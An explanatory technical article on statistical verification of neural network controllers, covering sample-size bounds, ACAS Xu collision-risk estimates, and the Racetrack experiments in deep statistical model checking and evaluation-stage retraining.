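# Statistical verification of neural network controllers in cars, aircraft, drones and racing

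## How a neural controller is checked by simulation

Statistical verification measures how reliably a controller does its job. Engineers run the controller many times in a simulator, each time with randomly drawn starting conditions and disturbances. They report the fraction of runs that meet a stated requirement, with a bound on how far that fraction may lie from the true probability. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking and have used it in hardware, biology and cybersecurity. In recent years researchers have applied it to neural networks that steer cars, advise pilots, fly drones and keep aircraft on a taxiway. The behaviour of such a network depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the vehicle will do, but running the network is easy by comparison.

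A run is one simulated execution, from a start state to success, failure or a time limit. A specification is a precise requirement that each run either meets or violates, such as "reach the goal without crashing".

### The closed loop

*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) uses adaptive cruise control as its running example. Sensors measure the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. The controller turns these measurements into a command, and actuators such as the throttle and brakes carry it out. The physical system under control, here the car in its traffic, is called the plant. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because each command changes the state of the plant, which changes the sensor readings used to choose later commands.

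Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write the loop in two lines, with x for the state of the plant, u for the command, N for the network and P for the plant:

u_k = N(x_{k−1})
x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k)

A run applies these two lines repeatedly. In a real vehicle, a sensor sits between x and N, so the network receives a camera image or an often noisy measurement of the state.

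Most research on verifying neural networks concerns a single call, with one input and one output, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023). That may be enough for an image classifier, but it isn't for a controller such as ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had compressed the system's large table of rules into a set of neural networks, and a typical requirement on a single output was that the network must command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The aircraft can still collide when a network meets this requirement, because the turn takes time and the advice may change a second later. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports a simulated flight in which the aircraft was already moving clear of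 the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that brought it back in. No rule of the form "in this situation, turn" excludes such a flight, because the turn itself caused the danger.

Checking the whole control loop is also mathematically harder than checking one pass through the network. Take a network of the common ReLU type, whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum. Deciding whether one pass can produce an output in a forbidden region is NP-complete, which makes it hard in the worst case but solvable in principle. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that whether the loop ever reaches a given state is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question in every case. In their proof, the plant only copies the network's output into the new state. The network carries out one step of a very simple computer with two counters, and the loop executes a whole program. Deciding whether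 the loop reaches a given state is then equivalent to deciding whether the program halts. A time limit makes the problem decidable for simple plants, though the number of cases to examine can still grow with every step.

### Runs as random samples

The usual model for a vehicle under random disturbance is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) gives the example of a slippery grid, where the action "right" leads to the intended square with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a square at the side. An MDP does not specify which action to take. A policy π does, by mapping what is observed to an action. Once the policy is fixed, no choice of action remains, and the MDP becomes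 a Markov chain that moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′).

In this step, π can be a table, a formula or a neural network, because the simulator only has to give it a state and read off an action. Applying the method to a neural network is called deep statistical model checking, a name introduced in the Racetrack studies. The state space doesn't have to be a grid either. For a car or a drone, the simulator draws start positions, gusts of wind and the movements of other vehicles from a probability distribution, called the environment model, and computes the rest.

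Each run either succeeds or fails. If every run uses fresh random draws, the runs are independent and all have the same unknown probability of success, so the ordinary statistics for tosses of a biased coin apply. A thousand one-second pieces cut from one long drive would not be independent, since each piece begins where the previous one ended.

### How many runs

Suppose the tester wants the measured success rate to lie within an error margin ε of the true one, and wants the procedure to deliver this with a confidence level of at least 1 − κ. A sufficient number of runs n is

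n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, trace this bound to a proof by Okamoto in 1959; many authors call it the Hoeffding bound, after a more general result. It gives these figures:

| Error margin ε | Runs at 95% confidence (κ = 0.05) | Runs at 99% confidence (κ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
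| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

If 17,892 of 18,445 runs succeed, the measured rate is 97%, and the tester can state with 95% confidence that the true rate lies between 96% and 98%. Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra runs, because the number of runs depends on κ only through a logarithm. Making the margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. The size of the network and the number of state variables affect how long each run takes, but not how many runs are needed.

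The bound has to hold whatever the true rate is, and the worst case is a rate near one half. Controllers worth deploying fail far less often than that, and for them an interval computed from the actual count of successes, such as the one by Clopper and Pearson, is much tighter. (Some popular textbook intervals are tighter still only because they miss the true value more often than they should.)

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Once that chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/p runs, the clean record supports a failure rate below p at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. A rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion, which would keep a single processor busy for 95 years at one second per run. If one run fails, supporting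 a rate below one in a thousand takes about 4,700 runs in total, and the tester must have planned for that beforehand. Adding runs until the record looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level. For very rare crashes, researchers use methods such as importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and reweights the results to correct for this.

### What the number refers to

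An estimate from statistical model checking applies only to the network, environment model and specification used to produce it. Retraining the network changes its policy and therefore the Markov chain, so the earlier simulation runs are no longer evidence about the retrained controller.

The choice of environment model can greatly change the estimated collision risk. Bak and Tran report that an earlier evaluation of the neural ACAS Xu estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC, two aircraft passing within a fixed small distance of each other) at about one in 10,000. That evaluation used noisy sensors and manoeuvres drawn from statistical models of real flights. Bak and Tran ran their own simulations with perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight, and start conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, they got an average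 of 17 NMACs per 1.5 million runs, or about one in 88,000. With the altitude gap closing during the encounter, they got 0.07 per 1.5 million, or about one in 21 million. All three figures are legitimate estimates for the same neural design, but each depends on its environment model, and the highest is about two thousand times the lowest.

The specification can also cover less than it seems to. Bak and Tran checked once per simulated second for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which they defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet. Two aircraft flying head-on at the top speeds in their model approach each other at 2,400 feet per second, so they could cross that zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques would extend the analysis to continuous time.

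### The exhaustive alternative

Exhaustive verification covers every state in a region of the model, while sampling covers only the runs drawn. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the control loop can reach from the allowed starts. If that set contains no dangerous state, no run of the model from those starts can fail, and no confidence level is needed. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a current tool that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the next state, repeats the calculation step by step, and splits the region into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose to decide. Other tools translate the network and plant into constraints for a general-purpose solver, which Li and colleagues say typically scales poorly. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing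 the Loop* that "scalability remains the central obstacle" and that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous vehicles. Where exhaustive methods do work, they can find failures that sampling misses, or prove that there are none. Bak and Tran searched backwards from collisions and usually found a failing flight in under a minute, including at speeds where 150 million random simulations had found none. They also proved safety, in 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, but only for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid.

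### From engineered to learned controllers

Statistical checks of control systems began with controllers that engineers had designed by hand. A PID controller bases its correction on the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model-predictive control uses a model of the controlled system to predict its behaviour a short time ahead and choose the best command. People write the rules for both. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that the rules in machine learning come from training data, so a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. They argue that this put learned components outside most existing safety standards, including DO-178C for airborne software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

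Sampling carried over to neural controllers with little change, because it never required reading a controller's rules. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2020) used the same statistical test to compare full and simplified versions of a Toyota powertrain model and to compare the settling times of a model-predictive and a neural lane-keeping controller. *Probabilistic Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Conformal Regression* (Fan, Qin and Deshmukh, 2020) proposed searching for system parameters that lead to violations, using prediction intervals built from a finite number of samples.

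*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) is the clearest demonstration from that year. It covers three simulated machines with neural controllers. A network with layers of 25 and 15 neurons drove a car out of a valley from a random position and speed, and had to reach the hilltop within 4, 7 or 10 seconds. A two-legged robot, whose controller had two layers of 400 neurons, started with its feet at random positions and speeds and had five seconds to walk a set distance without falling, drifting sideways or tilting more than 45 degrees. A network with seven layers of five neurons held a magnet above an electromagnet while the target height jumped at random, and the accumulated error had to stay under a limit. For each machine, the researchers tested whether the probability of meeting the specification exceeded a threshold, at 95% and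 99% confidence, and repeated every analysis 100 times. The average number of runs per analysis ranged from about 2 to about 330, and the slowest setting took 55 seconds on a desktop computer. The robot needed at most about 160 runs and less than a second, although its 400-neuron layers were too large for Verisig, one of the leading exhaustive tools of the time, to handle.

Two failed runs are enough to reject, at 95% confidence, the claim that a controller succeeds at least 90% of the time, because if the claim were true, two failures in a row would have at most a 1% chance of happening. The test needs more runs when the true success rate is close to the threshold. Higher thresholds would also require more runs; those for the car and the magnet were between 30% and 90%, far below what a regulator would require of a vehicle. The stopping rule may also make the results less reliable than the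 stated confidence. The program recalculated its confidence after each batch of runs and stopped once it was high enough. Budde and colleagues show that a closely related rule, which stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough, gives wrong results more often than its stated confidence level allows. In one magnet setting with a nominal confidence of 95%, only 92 of the 100 repetitions agreed with the majority, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

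Zarei and colleagues report no change to any of the three controllers as a result, and that is worth noticing, because a measurement can be correct and still leave the vehicle exactly as safe as before. To judge any study of this kind, a reader needs to know six things:

- What is the controller, and what does it receive as input?
- Where does the randomness come from, and how closely does it resemble the conditions of real use?
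- What exactly counts as a failure?
- What guarantee comes with the number, and at what confidence?
- How many runs, and how much computing time, did it take?
- What did the designers do differently once they had the answer?

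## Racetrack: measuring where a driving policy crashes

Racetrack began as a pencil-and-paper game. A player draws a track on squared paper, with a start line and a goal line, and drives a car from one to the other in as few moves as possible without hitting a wall. AI researchers later added random disturbances and adopted the game as a test problem for decision-making. In 2020 a group at Saarland University in Germany used it to try statistical model checking on a neural network that drove the car. Because the game is far simpler than real driving, the researchers could calculate the best result any driver could achieve and compare the network with it.

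### The rules

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues set out the exact rules in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in "Deep Statistical Model Checking"*. The track is a grid of cells, some of them walls. The state of the car consists of its position (x, y) and its velocity (d_x, d_y), which is the number of cells it moves per step in each direction. At every step the driver picks an acceleration (a_x, a_y). Each part can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine possible actions. The car then moves as follows:

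d_x′ = d_x + a_x and d_y′ = d_y + a_y
x′ = x + d_x′ and y′ = y + d_y′

The road is slippery, so in most of the experiments an action fails with probability 20% and the car keeps its old velocity. The car crashes if it leaves the grid or if the straight line of its move touches a wall cell. To check this, the program places evenly spaced points along the line and rounds each one to the nearest cell.

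Suppose the car is at (5, 5) with velocity (3, 1), a wall cell lies at (8, 6), and the driver chooses the acceleration (0, 1) to get past it. If the action works, the velocity becomes (3, 2). The car passes through (6, 6) and (7, 6) and lands on (8, 7), just clear of the wall. If the action fails, the velocity stays at (3, 1). The car passes through (6, 5) and (7, 6) and hits the wall at (8, 6). This move therefore has a 20% risk of crashing.

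Speed makes the problem worse. A car moving at three cells per step needs three successful braking actions to stop, and it covers three more cells if none fails. The chance that none fails is 0.8³, or about 51%. If only the first attempt fails, the stopping distance doubles to six cells. Driving slowly reduces the risk, but even a perfect driver will sometimes crash. At one cell per step, with two free cells ahead, the car hits the wall if three braking attempts in a row fail, which happens with probability 0.008.

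The group used three maps already common in AI research: Barto-small, Barto-big (also known as Barto-large) and Ring, where the car can take either of two routes to the goal. Barto-big has 990 cells, in a 30 by 33 grid.

### The network and what it learned to want

Klauck (2022), in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, gives the fullest account of the experiments. The policy is a very small neural network with 15 integer inputs: four for the car's position and velocity, eight for the distances to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three for the horizontal distance to the goal, the vertical distance, and their sum. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and nine outputs, one for each acceleration, for a total of 5,769 learned parameters.

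The group trained the network by deep Q-learning. For each of the nine actions, the network estimates the total reward from taking that action and then continuing to follow the network. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. Reaching the goal adds 100 points and a crash subtracts between 20 and 50, depending on the map. Each step of delay shrinks a later reward or penalty by 1%. The group chose these values because training worked with them. With heavier crash penalties the car learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with lighter ones it learned to crash quickly.

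A network can score highly on this reward and still drive dangerously. Suppose one route takes 20 steps and has a 10% chance of ending in a crash, while another takes 40 steps and has no chance of a crash. Even with the heaviest crash penalty, the risky route is worth about 69.5 points and the safe one about 66.9, so a perfectly trained network would take the risky route. The researchers therefore had to measure safety separately from the reward.

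### How deep statistical model checking works

The same group introduced the procedure in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). Klauck, a member of the group, built it into modes, an existing tool for statistical model checking. It works as follows:

1. The engineers write the game as a formal model in JANI, a file format that several verification tools can read. The model contains the map, the rules of movement and the chance that an action fails.
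2. They train the network separately and export its learned numbers to a file, from which modes rebuilds it.
3. modes places the car at rest in a chosen cell.
4. At each step modes gives the current state to the network and receives an action. It then draws at random whether the action fails, and computes the next state.
5. The run ends when the car reaches the goal or crashes, or after 10,000 steps.
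6. modes repeats this until it has enough runs, reports the fraction that met the specification, and moves on to the next cell.

The researchers call the network an oracle, because modes only asks it for actions. Mazouni and colleagues point out that the engineers need a formal model of the whole problem that a program can execute. (PyDSMC, a later tool, works with ordinary simulators instead.)

In some models, a network can pick an action that is not available in the current state. The run then enters an extra "stalled" state and never leaves it. The researchers decided against having modes take the network's next choice instead, because they wanted such errors to count against the network.

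The driving policy was checked against two specifications. The probability of "eventually crashed" should be low, and the probability of "not crashed until goal" should be high. The second is stricter because it also requires the car to reach the goal, so a car that stays parked forever meets only the first.

For each cell, the group set an error margin ε of 0.01 and a confidence level of 95% (κ = 0.05), for which the sample-size bound requires 18,445 runs. Klauck's map of the actual effort has cells with fewer than 512 runs and others with more than 16,000. This range fits the default stopping rule of modes, which Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020) describe in *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*. The tool keeps adding runs as long as

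n < (2 ln(2/κ) / ε²) · (1/4 − (|q̂ − 1/2| − 2ε/3)²)

Here n is the number of runs so far and q̂ is the fraction of them that met the specification. With the group's settings, the rule stops after about 18,400 runs if half of them succeed, about 7,000 if 90% succeed, about 1,200 if 99% succeed, and 489 if all succeed.

Nobody has fully proved that this rule achieves its stated confidence. In their 2024 work on sound methods, Budde and colleagues calculated how often it gives a correct interval and found no shortfall, but they note that the proof has gaps, especially for probabilities near one half. They recommend fixing the number of runs in advance and using the Clopper-Pearson interval, which has a complete proof and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same margin and confidence.

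Running simulations on several processors at once can also distort the result. Runs that crash tend to be shorter than runs that reach the goal, so they finish first. A program that counted results as they arrived would include too many crashes early on and could stop with too high an estimate. To avoid this, modes fixes in advance the order in which it accepts results from the processors.

### The heat maps

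After repeating the analysis for every cell, the group drew the results as heat maps of the track. Each cell's colour shows the probability that a car starting there at rest eventually crashes, though the crash may happen much further along the track.

On Barto-small, the crash probability is below 0.1 from most cells but relatively high in the left turn before the goal. On all three maps, it generally rises with distance from the goal, as expected, since a longer drive has more corners. The policy clearly crashes more often on Ring than on Barto-small, and Klauck reports crash probabilities above 0.25 over significant parts of the Ring map.

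The group's accounts of Barto-big conflict. Klauck reports values below 0.1 for most of it, while another account gives values above 0.5 for significant parts of both Barto-big and Ring. Neither account explains the difference, which is much too large to be sampling error. Either the two accounts are based on different networks or settings, or one contains a mistake.

Another reason to read the crash map of Barto-big carefully is that it makes the network look too good in the first half of the track. Klauck found many starting cells there from which the car often neither crashed nor reached the goal, but stopped or drove in circles until time ran out. The goal map counts these runs as failures, while the crash map does not. On the other two tracks, every run ended at the goal or in a crash, so the goal probability is one minus the crash probability.

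Some colour bands on the crash map are also narrower than the error margin of 0.01. The lowest covers probabilities below 0.002. If modes stopped after 489 runs without a crash, the results would support a crash probability below about 0.006 at 95% confidence. Supporting one below 0.002 would take about 1,500 runs without a crash. The measurements therefore can't reliably separate the two safest bands, but they can separate a cell at 0.05 from one at 0.5.

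Klauck acknowledges that safety-critical software often needs far lower failure rates than these. The group wanted to demonstrate the method and did not try to train the best possible driver.

For comparison, the group also tested a hand-written controller. It heads for the nearest goal cell and tries to keep its speed low enough to stop before any wall. When a wall blocks the direct way, it follows the wall until it can make progress again. This controller was only moderately worse than the network over large areas, but clearly worse near the start of Ring and in the first half of Barto-big. Klauck attributes this to the controller driving right beside the walls, where one failed action can be enough for a crash, while the networks had learned to keep their distance.

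### A slippery road, and the best possible driver

In a stress test on Barto-big, the group raised the chance that an action fails from 20% to 50% without retraining the network. The goal probability dropped over much of the track. Any policy would crash more often at that failure rate, so the drop alone doesn't show that the network is at fault. For comparison, the group used mcsta, a companion tool to modes, to calculate the highest goal probability that any policy could achieve.

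Call this highest probability V(s) for a car in state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 after a crash. For every other state,

V(s) = max over a of [ (1 − f) · V(s_a) + f · V(s_0) ]

where f is the probability that an action fails, s_a is the state that follows if action a works, and s_0 is the state that follows if the velocity stays the same. In the worked example above, s_0 is a crash, so with f = 0.2 the action (0, 1) is worth 0.8 times the value of being at (8, 7) with velocity (3, 2). The standard way to solve such equations is to start with 0 everywhere except at the goal and apply the formula again and again until the values settle. This requires going through all the states, which is practical only for models of moderate size.

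The network came close to the optimum only near the goal line and fell well short elsewhere. Klauck concludes that it fails the stress test and leaves analysts to decide whether to retrain the network or relax the test. The comparison is demanding, though, because the optimal policy is optimal for a road with 50% failures, while the network was trained at 20%. Some of the gap may come from poor training and some from training on a less slippery road. Klauck does not report running the optimal policy for 20% on the more slippery road, which would have separated the two causes.

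In one small area near the start line, the probability of reaching the goal rose under the harsher conditions, from below 0.25 to between 0.25 and 0.5. The network had learned to stop or drive in circles there, and the extra failures sometimes carried the car out of the area to where it could finish. An engineer who looked only at that area might have wrongly concluded that the network copes well with slippery roads.

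*The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies* (Hartmanns and Klauck, 2022) compares deep statistical model checking and exhaustive checking with a third approach, lightweight scheduler sampling, on Racetrack. ("Scheduler" and "strategy" both mean a policy.) Scheduler sampling needs neither a trained network nor a list of all states. It picks a random integer, typically 32 bits long, and uses a fixed scrambling function to turn that integer and the current state into an action. Each integer therefore defines a complete policy, which the computer doesn't have to store. The tool simulates many policies and reports the best and worst results.

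| Approach | Where the policy comes from | What the result describes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive checking | The calculation produces it | The best that any policy can do | The number of states |
| Scheduler sampling | Random draw | The best policy among those drawn | Good policies may be very rare |
| Deep statistical model checking | Training | One particular network | Gives no optimum to compare with |

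Drawing policies at random can be a poor way to find a good driver on a racetrack. As a rough calculation, suppose a drive takes 20 decisions, and three of the nine accelerations are acceptable each time. Only about one random policy in 3.5 billion would get all 20 right, and there are only 4.3 billion 32-bit integers to draw from. Real tracks allow more acceptable accelerations in some places and fewer in others, but a blind search would clearly take a long time. In addition, the highest of many estimates is often too high by chance.

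The three approaches measure different things, so they work best together. Anyone who plans to use a vehicle needs to know how well its own network drives, and neither the optimum nor the best random policy shows that. Comparing the network with the optimum shows engineers how much it could still improve. Hartmanns and Klauck call for tools that combine finding, evaluating and comparing policies.

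### What the training curve hid

Engineers usually follow training by plotting the average reward. On Barto-big, this average rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes (an episode is one practice drive) and was highest at the end, so an engineer would normally keep the later network. The heat maps show that its goal probability was indeed higher overall, but in one area near the start of the track it had fallen below 0.25.

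An average can hide a change like that. If the goal probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in 20 of 500 starting cells but rises by three percentage points in the other 480, the average still goes up. The heat map shows the engineers where the problem is, so they can start more practice drives there.

On Ring, the group trained one network with every practice drive beginning on the start line and another with each drive beginning at a random point on the track. The first network took about 17,000 episodes to reach the goal, and it happened to get there by the bottom route. Training then reinforced that route, and the network never learned to drive the top part of the map. With random starts, the car reached the goal soon after training began and learned to drive much more of the track. The training curves don't show that the first network never learned to drive half the map. Their final values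 also aren't comparable, because the reward shrinks with delay and a drive that starts close to the goal loses less of it.

Whether ignoring half of Ring is a fault depends on how people will use the car. If the car always starts on the line and the bottom route stays open, the top half hardly matters. If it can start anywhere, the network is useless over a large part of the track. The engineers choose the starting cells, so we can't settle this from the analysis.

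For their other networks, the researchers used random starts, which they had found more effective. They later built the measurement into training, in what they call evaluation stages.

### What it cost

Each call to the network took between 1 and 4 milliseconds, and loading it took at most 6 milliseconds. Klauck regards the extra time as negligible. In these experiments, the network needed fewer runs than the hand-written controller, whose results varied more and were therefore harder to estimate.

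The number of runs modes needed rose and then fell as training progressed. Barely trained networks crashed almost every time and well-trained ones reached the goal almost every time, so both needed few runs. Half-trained networks sometimes crashed and sometimes reached the goal, and they needed the most runs. The researchers call this an easy-hard-easy pattern. It follows from the stopping rule, which requires the most runs when the estimated probability is near one half.

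To test how the method scales, the group made larger maps by dividing each cell of Barto-big into 4, 9, 16 or 25 smaller cells. They lowered the failure probability to 10%, because the larger maps were harder to drive, and trained five networks for each map size. The resulting models ranged from millions of states to almost 150 million. The number of runs per starting cell hardly grew, and it varied more between networks than between map sizes. The time per starting cell grew roughly in proportion to the map size, since the car had further to drive.

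That is good evidence that the method can handle models with very many states. It is weaker evidence that the method can handle large networks, because the study varied the map and the amount of training but did not test the large image-processing networks that real cars use.

Covering a whole map takes longer on a finer grid because there are more starting cells. For a well-trained network on the largest map, it took hundreds of hours. Klauck reports 114,129 processing hours for the whole scalability study, and the group later reported a total of 158,377, or about 18 years on a single processor. The work is easy to divide because every run and every cell is independent. The group used five virtual machines with eight processor cores each.

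### Can all the cells be right at once?

The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately. A map of Barto-big has at most 990 cells, and fewer in practice because the car can't start inside a wall. Each estimate has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01, so on average up to about 50 cells could be wrong by that much, and nobody would know which ones.

The real number is probably much smaller, because the sample-size bound is conservative. With 18,445 runs and a true probability of one half, the estimate misses by more than 0.01 only about 0.7% of the time. At that rate, six or seven of the 990 cells would fall outside the margin. But an engineer who looks for the worst cell on the map is likely to pick one whose estimate is, by chance, worse than its true value, and the confidence level for a single cell does not account for that search.

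The simplest remedy is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. To have 95% confidence in all 990 cells together, the tester can allow each cell an error probability of 0.05/990, or about one in 20,000. Putting this into the sample-size bound gives

n ≥ ln(2 · 990 / 0.05) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 52,900

That is 2.9 times the original 18,445 runs per cell, and it raises the total for the whole map from 18 million runs to about 52 million. The union bound holds even if the errors in different cells are related, for instance because the simulations share random numbers.

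The number of runs per cell needed to cover all cells at once grows very slowly with the number of cells. The largest map in the scalability study has 24,750 cells, 25 times as many as the original 990, but needs only 30% more runs per cell, about 69,000.

A tester who cannot do the extra runs can accept a wider margin instead. With 18,445 runs per cell, as in the original map, the tester can be 95% confident that all 990 estimates lie within 0.017 of the true values. That margin is narrow enough for the main findings. The goal probability in the weak area on Barto-big is below 0.25, and a good network's would be far higher, a difference too large for the correction to explain. The correction matters more for small differences between neighbouring cells, or for a claim that no cell exceeds some limit.

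The group did not report a guarantee for whole maps. With the default stopping rule, they used far fewer than 18,445 runs in many cells, so the 0.017 margin may not hold for their maps. The same correction works for that rule and again multiplies the number of runs by about 2.9, so a cell where every run succeeds would need about 1,400 runs instead of 489.

### What the game leaves out

In Racetrack, the driving policy receives the car's exact position and speed. There is no other traffic, there are no speed limits or other traffic rules, and road conditions never change during a drive. Space and time are divided into coarse steps. Klauck acknowledges these simplifications and treats the game as a first approximation to driving. The game's crash probabilities cannot be converted into crash rates for a real car.

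The results are limited even within the game because all the heat maps assume that the car starts at rest, while a car in the middle of a race usually enters a corner at speed. A cell that looks safe from a standing start can be dangerous for a car that arrives there at three cells per step. Runs from the start line include such arrivals, so the risk affects the start line's colour, but the map doesn't show in which corner the crashes happened.

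Klauck and her colleagues dealt with part of this in TraceVis, a program that displays the results in three dimensions. It shows where the crashes happen and lets engineers follow single runs. To produce the data, they ran the analysis with up to 25 starting velocities per cell and recorded which wall cell the car hit. This took 17 hours on 25 virtual machines for Barto-small. For Barto-big, they used only 7 of the 25 velocities to save time, and it still took 20 hours.

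The model of the slippery road could also make the network look safer than it is, because each action fails independently of the one before. Real ice comes in patches, so one failure makes the next more likely. In the game, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.8%. If a whole stretch of road were either icy, with every action failing, or dry, with none failing, a 20% chance of ice would raise that probability to 20%. The average failure rate would be the same, but a driver who relied on a second or third attempt at braking would crash far more often. An engineer could add icy patches to the model and run the same analysis, as long as the state records whether the car is on one.

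Driving from camera images would take a larger change, because the network in Racetrack receives numbers directly from the model's state. A network that works from images would need an extra program to turn each state into a realistic picture, and the estimated crash probability would depend on how realistic those pictures are. Klauck leaves this to future work.

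## Racetrack: using the measurements to retrain the policy

The heat maps show where a network drives badly, and *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (DSMC) suggests retraining it in those areas. The Saarland group automated this in 2021, and Gros, Groß and colleagues extended the procedure in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023). Training pauses at regular intervals while the program measures how well the current network drives from each part of the map. The next round of training concentrates on the parts where it drives badly.

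### Evaluation stages

In the extended experiments, a network first completed 10,000 practice drives in the ordinary way. It then went through ten evaluation stages, each followed by 10,000 more practice drives, for a total of 110,000. At each stage the program placed the car at rest in every free cell and estimated its performance with ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.05. At these settings, the sample-size bound requires 738 runs per cell to estimate a probability, compared with 18,445 at the margin of 0.01 used for the original heat maps. The coarser estimate is accurate enough for deciding where to practise.

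The program can measure something other than the reward used in training. The group tried two versions, one based on the return (the total reward of a run, with later rewards counting for less) and one based on the goal probability. Engineers care about the goal probability, but it makes a poor training signal, because a network that gets one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise has nothing to learn from until it happens to reach the goal. With evaluation stages, the network still trains on the ordinary reward, and the goal probability only determines what it practises most.

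To write this as a formula, divide the possible starting states into regions J_1, J_2 and so on. In Racetrack each cell is a region. E(J) is the measured value of region J on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and β(J) is the share of drives that start there in the original task. One variant shifts the starts of the practice drives. In the 2021 version, the probability of starting in region J_i is

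p(J_i) = (1 − E(J_i)) · β(J_i) / Σ_j (1 − E(J_j)) · β(J_j)

The other variant, weighted replay, leaves the starts alone. Deep Q-learning stores the steps of past practice drives in a replay buffer and repeatedly draws some of them for the network to learn from. Normally every stored step has the same chance. Weighted replay gives each step a priority

δ = (1 − E(J) + ε_p)^α

where J is the region in which that drive started, and draws steps in proportion to their priorities. The small constant ε_p ensures that no step drops out completely. The exponent α sets the strength of the effect, from none at α = 0 to full at α = 1.

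Take a map with three regions that are equally common as starting points:

| Region | Goal probability E | 1 − E | Share of starts, 2021 formula | Share of starts with ε_p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near the goal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% | 16% |
| B, a long bend | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% | 25% |
| C, a dead end | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 59% |

The last column follows the 2023 version, which adds ε_p to 1 − E in the formula for the starts as well. Under the 2021 formula, a region with a measured value of exactly 1 would get no more practice drives, and a network can lose a skill that it no longer practises. The constant also reduces the effect of measurement errors. With a margin of 0.05, the true value for region A could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1, so its weight could range from 0 to 0.10 under the 2021 formula and from 0.20 to 0.30 with the constant.

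If only 10% of drives in the original task started in C, 30% in B and 60% in A, the 2021 formula would give C about 45% of the practice starts instead of 75%. With weighted replay and α = 1, a stored step has a priority of 0.95 if its drive began in C and 0.25 if it began in A, so the network learns from a given step from a C drive 3.8 times as often as from one from an A drive.

### Results on three maps

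The group tested both variants on Barto-big and on two maps of its own, Maze and River, which have dead ends that the car must back out of. Actions failed with probability 50% on Barto-big and River, but only 10% on Maze, because its long, narrow passages are already difficult. For comparison, the group also trained networks by plain deep Q-learning and by a standard form of prioritised replay, which trains more often on steps where the network's prediction was furthest off. All networks trained on the same number of practice drives.

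In the 2021 experiments, evaluation stages reduced the variance of the return between starting cells by up to about half on Maze and River. The average return rose somewhat on both maps, so the variance did not fall merely because the network got worse in its good cells. The average goal probability rose too, with the largest gains in the dead ends. On Barto-big, neither the variance nor the goal probability was better than with plain deep Q-learning, which the group attributes to the map's simpler layout. The group also counted training visits to each cell of River. Plain training covered the map fairly evenly, while weighted replay concentrated on the difficult parts, as intended.

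The reduction in variance was smaller in the 2023 experiments, up to about 40%. The 2023 results also come from the best of several training runs, whereas the 2021 results are averages. The average is more informative for an engineer who has time for only one training run.

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* also covers other training methods. With a variant called dueling deep Q-learning, evaluation stages hardly changed the average return over the whole of Maze but improved results in the difficult areas. With an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and a second estimates how good the situation is, the car never found the goal from most of Maze. Evaluation stages helped somewhat there, and they significantly raised the goal probability on Barto-big. This suggests that they brought no gain on Barto-big earlier because plain deep Q-learning already performed about as well there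 as was possible with this training.

Both methods got the same number of practice drives, but that count excludes the runs used for measuring. On a map with 500 free cells, ten stages with 738 runs per cell add up to 3.7 million simulated drives, more than 30 times the number of practice drives. A measuring run takes less computation than a practice drive because the network doesn't learn during it. Still, the comparison would have been fairer if plain training had received the same total computing time.

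### Why the final test needs fresh runs

In 2021, the group compared the finished networks in a separate analysis with ε = κ = 0.01, for which the bound requires 26,492 runs per cell. The results from the evaluation stages could not replace this analysis because training continued after the last stage and changed the networks.

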